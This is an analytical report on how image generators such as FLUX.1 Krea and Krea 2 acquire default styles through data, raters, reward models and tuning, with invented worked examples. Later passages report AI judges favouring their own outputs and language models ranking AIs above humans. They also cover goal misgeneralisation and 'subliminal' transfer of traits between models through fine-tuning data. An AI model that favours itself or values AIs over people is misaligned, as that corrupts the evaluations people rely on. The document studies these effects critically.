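Krea (2025) released the weights of FLUX.1 Krea on July 31, 2025. Black Forest Labs, the company behind the Flux models, supplied the starting point, flux-dev-raw, a checkpoint from before any aesthetic tuning. *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details* reports that Krea wanted it because many downloadable models had been tuned so much that they were hard to move to a new style. The raw checkpoint made worse pictures than finished models did, but it could depict common objects, people and camera angles. Krea's staff saw no AI look in its pictures, which ranged from rough to beautiful.

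The starting point matters because tuning multiplies the probabilities a model already has. A style that appears in 10% of a model's pictures needs its odds multiplied by 9 to reach half of them, while a style that earlier tuning has cut to three pictures in 10,000 needs a factor of about 3,300.

Krea first fine-tuned the checkpoint on pictures its staff had picked by hand, along with some made by Krea 1, its earlier model. It then ran several rounds of preference tuning. The annotators knew the model's weaknesses well, and Krea had them follow one clear artistic direction instead of collecting a broad range of opinions. Krea found that fewer than a million pictures were enough for good results, whereas pretraining uses billions.

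In its announcement of *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, Black Forest Labs calls the model "opinionated" and confirms that it has an architecture compatible with FLUX.1 Dev, the standard version. The gloss of FLUX.1 Dev is therefore not a fixed result of its architecture. If the raw checkpoint had no AI look, FLUX.1 Dev must also have acquired most of its gloss after pretraining, but this inference relies on Krea's description of the checkpoint. FLUX.1 Krea also learned part of its look from another model, Krea 1, whose pictures were among its training examples. The project shows that post-training can give a model a particular look, but it doesn't show what a model would produce if nobody had given it one.

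Black Forest Labs also says that people liked the new model about as much as one of its closed models, but gives no figures. Outside tests have been small. *The rise of opinionated models* (2025) compares pictures that FLUX.1 Krea and OpenAI's generator made from Claude's descriptions of three photographs. OpenAI's pictures were shinier. The author found OpenAI's version of a cat photograph more correct but much preferred Krea's.

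The portrait test was less fair. The author criticised OpenAI's version for its heavily blurred background, but Claude's description included "a soft bokeh effect", which means a blurred background. To the extent that Krea's version avoided the blur, it didn't follow the prompt.

*Hands-on with Krea 1*, a blogger's comparison, found that the earlier model sometimes produced a raw look but was "far from being a consistent outperformer". The best measured evidence is still Guo and colleagues' finding that FLUX.1 Krea followed anti-aesthetic requests better than FLUX.1 Dev.

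### The argument against averaging tastes

Krea partly blames the AI look on developers who pool ratings from people with different tastes. In an announcement quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*, Krea accepts that large and varied sets of ratings help with anatomy or legible text, where there is a right answer, but calls mixing tastes "almost adversarial" for aesthetics. Its example is a model tuned on the choices of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. The model would suit neither of them, though one tuned on a single user's choices would suit that user. The short notes in *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) list simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a narrow range of colour treatments as the typical results of mixing.

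Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose half the raters are fashion lovers and half are minimalists.

| Picture | Fashion lovers' score | Minimalists' score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Minimalist drawing | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Soft, symmetrical portrait | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 73% of fashion lovers but only 12% of minimalists would choose the fashion photograph over the soft portrait. Together, the two groups would choose the portrait 57% of the time, and they would choose it over the minimalist drawing just as often. A reward model trained on these votes would score the portrait about 0.3 higher than the other two. Although the portrait is neither group's favourite, ideal tuning at β = 0.1 would raise its share from a third to 91% if all three started out equally common.

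This depends on both groups liking the compromise fairly well. If both scored the portrait 1 instead of 2, it would lose to both other pictures, and the tuned model would make fashion photographs and minimalist drawings about equally often. Each group would dislike about half of what it got, but the pictures wouldn't be bland.

The example also shows a weakness in Krea's conclusion. If a developer can offer only one default and knows nothing about the user, the soft portrait is the best choice, with an average score of 2. A model tuned for fashion lovers would please them more but would average only 1.5 across everyone. Krea's approach makes sense for people who share its taste or can choose between models with different styles, but it is not obviously better for a single product that everybody uses.

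The look may come mainly from raters sharing a taste for smooth skin and soft light, rather than from averaging their choices. Mannering and colleagues' participants, for example, tended to rank attractive faces higher, and a taste that most people share would persist however raters were selected. A researcher could test this by tuning a separate copy of a model on each rater's choices and another copy on everyone's. Averaging would be the cause if the single-rater models were varied and only the pooled model was bland, but not if most of the single-rater models came out glossy.

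Krea only partly followed its own argument when it built Krea 2, the 2026 model family whose training Lee and colleagues describe. A single "general aesthetic" reward drove the last stage of tuning. Krea also fine-tuned separate versions for different visual domains and then merged their weights into one general model, which is another kind of averaging. Lee and colleagues report that merging helped less in the later stages because the versions' improvements began to conflict.

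### Keeping the look out of the training data

Krea also blamed aesthetic predictors in its 2025 announcement, describing LAION's as heavily biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Many such scorers are built on versions of CLIP that process pictures at only 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, a face that fills half the height of the picture is 112 pixels tall, too small to show pores. A scorer of this kind may be unable to tell waxy skin from natural skin, in which case it can't penalise waxiness.

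For Krea 2, the company used quality and aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, and did not show the model high-scoring pictures more often. Lee and colleagues give the example of motion blur, which a quality filter may treat as a fault even when the photographer intended it. They do not publish the score cutoffs.

They also argue that an ugly picture can be useful if its caption describes it accurately. A model that sees blurred photographs with captions that mention blur can learn to associate the blur with those words, and users can then ask for it or avoid it. To avoid it, they can use a negative prompt, which takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

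ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε(z, c) − w·ε(z, n)

Here n is the negative prompt, such as "blurry, oversaturated". Each step moves the image away from what the network associates with those words. If a filter has removed every blurred picture from the training data, the network has learned little about what "blurry" looks like, so subtracting its prediction helps little. This is consistent with the work of Liang and colleagues, who succeeded by using quality scores as labels instead of filters.

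Krea excluded AI-generated pictures from pretraining and trained its own classifiers to find them. Lee and colleagues say that even a small proportion of these pictures biased the model's output. They attribute this to synthetic pictures being easier to learn, which they say in effect limits how good the model can become. They don't say how small the proportion was or how large the bias was.

Later tuning can magnify the effect of a small share of the training pictures. If 2% of them had the gloss of an older generator, one would expect about 2% of the base model's output to have it too. If the reward model scored those glossy outputs 1 point higher than the rest, ideal tuning at β = 0.25 would raise their share to 53%. A look that a model picked up from its predecessors could then become its default, even if the developer's reward model scored it only moderately higher.

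The exclusion applies only to pretraining. Krea's preference tuning began with machine-made pairs, most of which included at least one picture from the model itself, and reinforcement learning uses the model's own pictures by design. This is consistent with the exclusion, since a model can learn from its own bad pictures when they are the rejected half of a pair. FLUX.1 Krea is harder to reconcile with the later policy, because its developers deliberately fine-tuned it on another model's pictures and found that this made training more stable.

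### When preference tuning makes both pictures less likely

Preference tuning is meant to make a model more likely to produce images like the preferred one in each training pair. But Lee and colleagues found that, across different mixtures of preference data, their model often became less likely to produce either the preferred image or the rejected one.

The loss in direct preference optimisation can fall even when the preferred image becomes less likely, because it depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected images. Suppose training cuts the preferred image's probability to 37% of what it was and the rejected image's to 5%. With β = 1, their implicit rewards are then −1 and −3. The gap has grown from 0 to 2, so the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13.

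If the winning and losing kinds of picture each made up 10% of the model's output before tuning, they make up 3.7% and 0.5% after tuning. The 15.8 percentage points they lost have gone to kinds of picture that were not in the comparison.

Lee and colleagues point out that this would be desirable if both pictures were worse than the model's usual output, but they aren't always. In their training runs, the model drifted from what it had learned in pretraining, and its pictures later developed fine-grained artefacts. They added a term to the loss and changed the formula to reduce the drift, calling the result STPO. They do not give the new formula or compare results with and without it.

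This complicates the idea that a tuned model has the taste of its raters. Raters can reject a glossy picture A for a slightly less glossy B, and training can then lead the model to make more pictures like C, which no rater has seen. Some features of a default style may therefore be side effects of the training method. Lee and colleagues mention only artefacts, so it is an open question whether the same drift also changes light, colour or composition.

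### A diversity reward that has to stay on

Krea trained Krea 2's prompt expander in two stages. The expander first learned from short, casual requests paired with detailed captions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded captions that led to attractive pictures and stayed faithful to the request. The risk of a single house style was greatest when the rewards for the pictures dominated.

To remedy this, Krea rewarded the expander when several expansions of the same prompt produced different pictures. It measured the differences with DINOv3, a newer version of DINO. When the team tried to phase out this reward during training, the expander's output quickly became less varied once the reward's weight was too small, so the team had to keep the reward on throughout.

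An invented example shows why. Suppose the expander can write the same safe caption every time, for a quality reward of 1, or write varied captions, for an average quality reward of 0.9 and a diversity score of 0.5. If λ is the weight on diversity, the varied captions earn

0.9 + 0.5λ

The varied captions score above the safe caption's 1 only when λ is above 0.2. They score 0.15 higher than the safe caption when λ is 0.5, but 0.05 lower when λ is 0.1, and further training then moves the expander back to the safe caption. The variety lasts only while the reward favors it, because the expander does not learn a preference for variety itself.

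This is one of the more informative observations in the Krea 2 report, because the team changed one thing and watched the result. But Lee and colleagues don't publish diversity scores or say at what weight the collapse began. The measure may also miss similarities in style, which matter most here. DINOv3 could count pictures of a dog, a castle and a bowl of soup as very different even if all three had the same golden light.

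### Letting users choose the look

If people's tastes differ, a developer can learn each user's taste instead of choosing one for everyone. Midjourney, for example, lets users build a personal profile by choosing between pictures. In the example of the fashion lovers and minimalists, personalisation would give both groups pictures they score at 3, a better result than either the compromise or a model tuned for one group would produce.

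A few choices might be enough to identify a user's taste. Suppose a new user is equally likely to belong to either group and chooses a fashion photograph over a minimalist drawing. The chance that this user is a fashion lover rises from 50% to 95%, and a second choice of the same kind raises it to 99.8%. As a first choice, picking the fashion photograph over the soft portrait would raise it only to 86%, so a good test would use bold pictures. Real tastes are far more complicated than two groups, and the same person may want a glossy image for an advert and a grainy one for an album cover.

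Personalisation also can't easily recover what earlier tuning has removed. If a model almost never makes bleak photographs, users who would like them will rarely see one to choose. This is another reason to start from a raw checkpoint, as Krea did.

Other controls let users specify a style directly. Krea 2's style-reference system takes one or more pictures and applies their style to a new subject. Users can adjust the strength of each reference and blend several. Lee and colleagues say one of the most common problems was that objects from the reference picture appeared in the new one, so a user who wanted the colours of a beach painting might also get the beach. They trained the system with a self-supervised method and then with preference tuning, but they report no measurements of how well it separates style from content. Heyn's *Krea 2 Prompting Guide + Examples* (2026) also describes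 an adjustable creativity setting.

Businesses can go further and retrain a model on their own style. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offers companies a license to the model's weights, which they can fine-tune on their own products or visual style. Users can also train Krea 3, released in October 2026, on a particular product, person or style, according to gen-ai.news' *Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (2026). Krea has published a technical report on this model too, but Krea 3 edits existing pictures. These already have their own light and composition, so the model has much less to fill in, and a good editing model should mostly preserve their look.

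These controls can make a model produce styles other than its default, but someone who types only "a photo of flowers" still gets the style the developer chose.

### Does replacing a look make a model neutral?

Krea's models also have a default style. Replicate, which hosts Krea 2, praises its "strong built-in aesthetic" in a blog post titled *Krea 2 is your model for aesthetics*. Even with a short prompt, portraits look like film photographs with a muted mood. Many people may prefer this to waxy skin and saturated colour, but it is just as much a stylistic choice, since most photographs today are not taken on film.

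Krea also made choices about style when it trained the prompt expander. It included extra examples of artistic, visually rich pictures and added a slight bias towards photography for requests that seemed to call for realism. Lee and colleagues say the aim was to cover both artistic and realistic requests without imposing a house style. But a request for "a cat reading a book" could reasonably produce a photograph or a drawing, and the training examples affect how often users get each.

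Krea claims on its website that simple prompts give a wide range of pictures, and it shows four results for "horse rearing" beside four from an unnamed "industry standard model". Four pictures chosen by the seller can't establish how varied a model is. Even if the claim is true, the model could vary its subjects and compositions widely while keeping the same muted colours.

The two main versions of Krea 2 suggest that the strength of a model's default style depends partly on how much tuning it gets. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Medium* describes a model with extensive post-training and especially consistent pictures, while Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* describes one with softer post-training and rawer, more flexible results. This fits the idea that tuning narrows a model's range, but Large is also more than twice the size of Medium, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. The less-tuned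 version isn't neutral either, since its pictures still reflect the sources Krea chose for it.

It is hard to define a neutral default. A model could match the proportions of styles in its training data, but that would favour whatever people photograph and upload most. It could make every style equally common, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a style, and most people who ask for flowers probably don't want a woodcut as often as a photograph. Users could choose a style each time, but many would find that tedious.

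Some users have already started to change Krea's choices by sharing LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model without replacing it. For each large table of weights it adjusts, a LoRA stores two thin tables whose product is added to the original. At rank 32, the thin tables are 32 numbers wide, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 original they would hold only 1.6% as many numbers. F16 offers a rank-32 LoRA, *Krea 2 Turbo — SDA Diversity LoRA (v1.0)*, to bring back variety in Krea 2's fast version.

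Another modified version of the same model, *Krea-2-Turbo_clear*, reduces noise, makes colours more vivid and gives skin a slight reddish tint. At least one user wanted the clean, saturated pictures that Krea had worked to get away from.

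## Did anyone choose these tastes?

Krea chose a look and trained its models towards it. Most default styles came from many people's small decisions about other things. People smiled for photographs that ended up in training data, others clicked on the nicer of two pictures, and engineers decided how long to keep tuning.

An invented example shows how tuning can turn raters' weak preference into a strong one in the model. Suppose that half of a base model's portraits show someone smiling, and that raters choose the smiling version of a portrait 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that preference to a score gap of 0.2. Ideal tuning at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a smile by 7.4, so 88% of the tuned model's portraits smile. With indifferent raters the share would have stayed at 50%, and with a much stronger penalty (β = 1) it would have reached only 55%. The increase to 88%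 depended on both the raters' slight preference and the engineer's setting of β, but neither the raters nor the engineer chose that result.

### Five routes to a taste

A model can acquire a taste in at least five ways. Each involves human decisions, but the decisions are usually about something other than the taste.

| Route | What someone decided | What nobody decided | What would point to this route |
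|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | Which sources to collect | How often each mood or kind of light appears in them | The untuned base model has the trait about as often as matching training images do |
| Inheriting raters' taste | Whom to ask, and what to ask them | What those people happen to like | The same raters favour the trait in new pictures |
| Errors in the scorer | Which scorer to use | Its mistakes | The scorer favours the trait where its own raters don't |
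| Magnifying a small bias | How hard and how long to tune | The final share of pictures with the trait | The trait keeps spreading during tuning, although the scorer favours it only slightly |
| Learning from other models' pictures | Whether to train on generated images | Which habits come with them | Removing generated images from the training data weakens the trait |

The routes overlap. For example, a model that learns from another model's pictures may indirectly pick up the taste of that model's raters. Most of these observations require access to the training data, the base model or the original raters, so outsiders can't make them.

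### Following the cheerful face

Cheerful faces are a useful trait to trace because researchers have measured several of the links, though rarely in the same model. The faces in web data are mostly happy or neutral. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran an expression classifier on 79,902 faces from LAION's largest dataset and found that fear, disgust and surprise were comparatively rare. The classifier also labelled women as happy, and men as angry, more often than chance would predict. It is only 66% accurate on a standard test, but researchers can look for the same difference between women and men in generated pictures.

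Generators show a similar pattern. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that in 602 pictures from DALL-E 3 and Ideogram, made to study stereotypes about occupations, 73% of the women smiled but only 30% of the men. Women also smiled more than men in the output of all four generators in *Strike a POSE* (2026). Models copying their training data would explain this gap, but so would raters who shared the stereotype, so the link to the data is only inferred. Men outnumbered women by about two to one in the 602 pictures, so only about 43% of the people smiled, which limits how cheerful one can call the default.

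When Mannering and colleagues edited faces, they found little sign that scorers had learned to favour smiles from their raters, even though photographs with gloomy themes got lower scores in the contests behind LAION's predictor. Smiling was one of the 40 attributes they varied, but it was not among the five most strongly correlated with the score for any of the seven scorers. ImageReward's scores even tended to fall as mouths opened. HPSv3, however, usually scored a happy face above an angry one when the prompt asked for anger. Both results make sense if HPSv3 penalises anger and fear more than it rewards smiles, in which case "a pull towards cheerful faces" slightly misdescribes the trait.

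Nobody seems to have shown HPSv3's annotators the same pairs, so it is unclear whether they share this taste. If they would also pick the happy face for a prompt about anger, HPSv3 reproduces their preferences correctly, but if they would pick the angry one, it is in error.

Automatic judges make errors. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a vision-language model was too lenient about unreadable text and misaligned layouts, which people consistently noticed. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that such models matched people's overall ratings but were much worse at detecting incorrect anatomy.

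But a rating error can change what a generator draws only if it favours some faces over others. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), four AI models gave faces average attractiveness ratings between 4.4 and 5.2, while people's ratings averaged 3.0. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect on tuning, so higher averages alone would not give a generator a taste.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of tuning directly. They wrote 30 neutral prompts, each with a blank for an emotion, and filled it with each of four emotions. They then used BLIP to score how well each face showed the emotion in the prompt.

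| Generator | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Flux Krea | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

DanceFlux, which was tuned from Flux Dev, became better at happy faces and much worse at the other three. The cause isn't obvious, because its developers used scores from HPSv2.1 and CLIP, not HPSv3, and HPSv2, a close relative of HPSv2.1, usually picked the angry face when the prompt asked for one. Tuning seems to have made DanceFlux bad at drawing anger even though the scorer was usually right about it.

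This may have happened because the tuning prompts rarely mentioned anger, so the generator learned to make pleasant faces, and nothing in training corrected it. Counting the emotions in those prompts could test this guess. A small bias that got magnified is a less likely cause, unless HPSv2.1's occasional mistakes were very large.

Nobody seems to have measured whether smiles pass from one image model to another through generated training pictures, although Krea reports that even a small proportion of such pictures biased its model's output. Researchers could test this using the fine textures that let software identify which model made a picture. If a new model's smiling faces had an older model's texture and its other faces didn't, the smiles would probably have come from the older model.

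There is also evidence against a general pull towards cheerfulness. In *Generating Fearful Images*, Mehta and Buntain (2024) used classifiers to label the emotions in 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion users and in the resulting pictures. They found much more fear in the pictures than in the prompts, and a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 gave a similar result. But they measured the emotion that a whole picture evokes, not the expression on a face, so the study doesn't rule out a bias towards pleasant faces. A prompt for a ruined castle at night might also contain no fearful words, even though a good picture of one would probably be frightening. The emotions in prompts and pictures were only weakly correlated, so the two classifiers may not have measured the same thing.

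The evidence is more complete for a bias towards attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues found this bias in people, in reward models, and in generators tuned on the reward models' scores. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore, and made 5,000 pictures after each of three rounds of training. Average estimated attractiveness trended upwards in both generators, and the faces became younger and more often female. These changes over successive rounds are good evidence that the tuning caused them. We still partly have to infer that the reward models learned the bias from people, because the study's 47 participants were not the people whose choices trained those models.

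### Do models that judge pictures favour generated ones?

Systems that both draw and judge pictures are the strongest candidates for having a preference in the sense of a ranking. *UniCorn* (2026) describes a single model that makes pictures, judges them and trains on its own judgements, including examples of turning a poor picture into a better one. Its rankings therefore affect what it draws, and a quirk in its judgement could spread to its pictures without any further human decision.

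If such a model favoured generated pictures over human work, or its own pictures over everyone else's, that would suggest a taste people had not simply given it. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) had six vision-language models rate the creativity of two sets of pictures from 1 to 5.

| Pictures | People's average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| 992 images from DALL-E 3 | 2.39 | 2.67 to 3.63 |
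| 1,500 hand-drawn sketches | 2.95 | 1.79 to 2.19 |

All six models rated the generated images higher than people did and the sketches lower. Orwig and Beaty conclude that the models prefer AI-generated images, but the two sets also differ in other ways. The sketches are sparse line drawings that participants built from an incomplete shape, different people rated each set, and the models received different instructions for each. The models may just give plain drawings lower ratings. A fair test would need human pictures as detailed and finished as the generated ones.

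*Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) compared real images with generated ones of very similar content and found that image-search models tended to rank the generated ones higher. Adding generated images to the search models' training data made the bias worse. The closer match in content makes this better evidence of a bias towards generated images, but the models were estimating relevance to a search query, not beauty.

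Guo and colleagues found that HPSv3 scored clean generated pictures 5.9 points higher on average than real photographs, even when the prompts described the photographs. But they had chosen photographs that were deliberately blurred, grainy or otherwise unconventional, so the result probably has more to do with polish than with who made the pictures.

There seems to be no published test of whether a model prefers its own pictures to another model's. *EduIllustrate* (2026), in which models scored illustrated lessons, comes fairly close. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave its own lessons 88.8%, while GPT-5 gave them 79.6%. GPT-5 gave its own lessons 81.8%, which was 20.6 points more than Gemini gave them. A difference in strictness can't explain both gaps, because a stricter judge would have scored both sets lower. The two judges' favouritism adds up to 29.8 points, but with only two judges, all of it could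 come from either one. The lessons also contain text, so the judges may not have been favouring the pictures.

Models can favour their own captions too. In an example from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), DeepSeek-VL2 gave a high score to its own caption, which mistook a bow for a blowgun, while most other models scored the caption lower.

There is much more research on text, and its results conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight models favoured their own medical answers, ranking them an average of 1.2 positions higher than the other judges did. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, 9 were biased against it, and 3 had almost no bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for model-written text but have no detectable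 extra preference for their own.

The same paper cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If this also applies to pictures, a model might favour generated images because they are typical, and its own because they are the most typical.

Any test of this kind should hide who made each picture. Haverals (2025) found in *The human-authorship halo* that attributing a literary passage to a human gave it an advantage of about 14 percentage points with human readers and 34 with AI models. A model that favours generated pictures in a blind test might therefore favour human work when the pictures are labelled.

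The test would also need a human comparison. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), 11,123 people chose a favourite from 50 unlabelled pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. Among the people most negative about AI art, 47% chose a generated picture, compared with 60% of the most positive. Random choice would give 52%. A model that picked generated pictures 55% of the time would be well within the range of human taste.

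### How far does the comparison with language models go?

Language models also have preferences that their developers did not plan. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted scores to 500 outcomes, using a formula similar to Bradley–Terry. Larger models chose more consistently. For the largest, the chance of a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, was below 1%. Some of the preferences were alarming, such as valuing AIs above humans. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have developed value systems.

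Critics have questioned whether these preferences are consistent and whether they influence behaviour. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is easy to fit scores to a fixed list of outcomes. They use a harder test, based on the principle that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. GPT-5.4 passed in only 41% of cases, meaning that its likelihood of choosing a version never fell as the versions improved. It passed in 59% when it reasoned first.

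This test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently, a 59% pass rate would mean only about one step in 12 went the wrong way. The results are evidence of real inconsistency, but they don't show that the preferences are random.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the consistent rankings in seven models and then tested whether the models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is about chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 77% of the time, so they were able to improve their work. The models also produced worse work when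 the money would go to a harmful cause, which shows that they were not ignoring the sponsor.

The analogy works best for reward models. Like language models, they learn from human choices and can end up with rankings that nobody specified. But Zhou and Ackerman's results show that a consistent ranking is not necessarily a goal. The analogy is weaker for ordinary image generators, which can't rank outcomes and have no separate task on which an experimenter could measure extra effort.

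Language models and image models also differ in how far trained preferences carry over to new situations. Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, and found that its political bias fell in new scenarios too. Together with Zhou and Ackerman's results, this suggests that preferences carry over to similar questions more easily than to other kinds of behaviour. DanceFlux has almost the opposite problem, because its pleasant look carried over even to prompts for something else.

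This could be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns something that worked in training but differs from what its developers wanted. In a standard example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

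In the same way, "make a pleasant picture" and "make the requested picture well" would earn similar rewards if nearly all the tuning prompts described pleasant things. A developer could test this by repeating the tuning with many more prompts for angry and frightened faces, and a scorer that judges them correctly. But the word "goal" fits the game-playing agent better, because the agent gets past obstacles to reach the end of the level. Nobody has shown an image generator doing anything comparable.

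Research on language models suggests that tastes can also spread between models in a less obvious way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which one model was told, for example, "You are obsessed with cats" and then continued sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes came to favour cats too. If image models worked this way, even a generated circuit diagram could pass on a taste for soft light, so removing glossy generated pictures from the training data would not be enough to stop that taste from spreading.

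There is no evidence yet that this happens with pictures, and we have reasons to expect it to be uncommon. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the two models had different base models, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a particular method of fine-tuning. A company that trained a new generator from scratch would be using neither a shared base model nor LoRA.

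### Is it only statistics?

A sceptic could accept all this evidence and still say that a generator has no values, because it assigns probabilities to pictures, and drawing one at random doesn't involve wanting anything. On this view, saying that a model has taste adds nothing to a description of those probabilities. It may even do harm by making the model sound responsible for decisions that people made about data, raters and tuning.

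The sceptic is probably right that today's generators want nothing, but their dispositions can still matter, whatever people call them. A car that pulls to the left doesn't wish to, but its driver and mechanic still need to know about it. Someone who asks for an angry face and gets a pleasant one has a similar problem. Calling every default "statistics" also hides the difference between persistent defaults and those that users can easily override.

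The difference between a disposition and a goal matters most when someone tries to change the model. If a look only reflects probabilities, new data or different tuning should change it, and nothing in the model will work to restore it. A system that pursued the look as a goal might still find another way to produce it. The evidence so far fits the sceptic's view, since Krea got a different look from the same architecture by tuning it differently. Agents that revise their own pictures would need separate tests.

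A developer may not have chosen a default when the model acquired it, but is responsible for keeping it after learning about it, because keeping it is then a choice.

### When a score replaces the value

Developers may not notice a default if they judge their models mainly by a score. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture helps explain why. A score is clear and easy to compare, while the value it stands for is rich and hard to put into words, so people gradually come to base their decisions on the score. A student who came to university to understand history might start choosing courses to protect a grade average. Nguyen is concerned partly about autonomy, because the student is now using someone else's measure to decide what is worth learning.

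Guo and colleagues apply the idea of value capture both to developers' goals and to the AI's goal in training. It fits developers much better, because they presumably had a richer idea of beauty to lose, while a generator tuned on a reward score never did. A team would show a clear sign of value capture if it released the higher-scoring of two models even though its own staff preferred the other one's pictures. Krea did roughly the reverse when its staff disliked popular models' pictures and stopped trusting the usual aesthetic scores.

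LAION's predictor is a good example of this process. Schuhmann chose its design by eye, the kind of personal judgement that is hard to put into words. According to Taylor and colleagues, computer-vision researchers now commonly use LAION's highest threshold, 6.5, to mark high-quality images. Ding and colleagues, who study attacks on image generators, defined "generation aesthetics" as the percentage of pictures that score above it. None of WikiArt's abstract paintings reaches 6.5. Nobody decided that abstract painting was ugly, but by this definition a generator that made only pictures like these would score zero for aesthetics.
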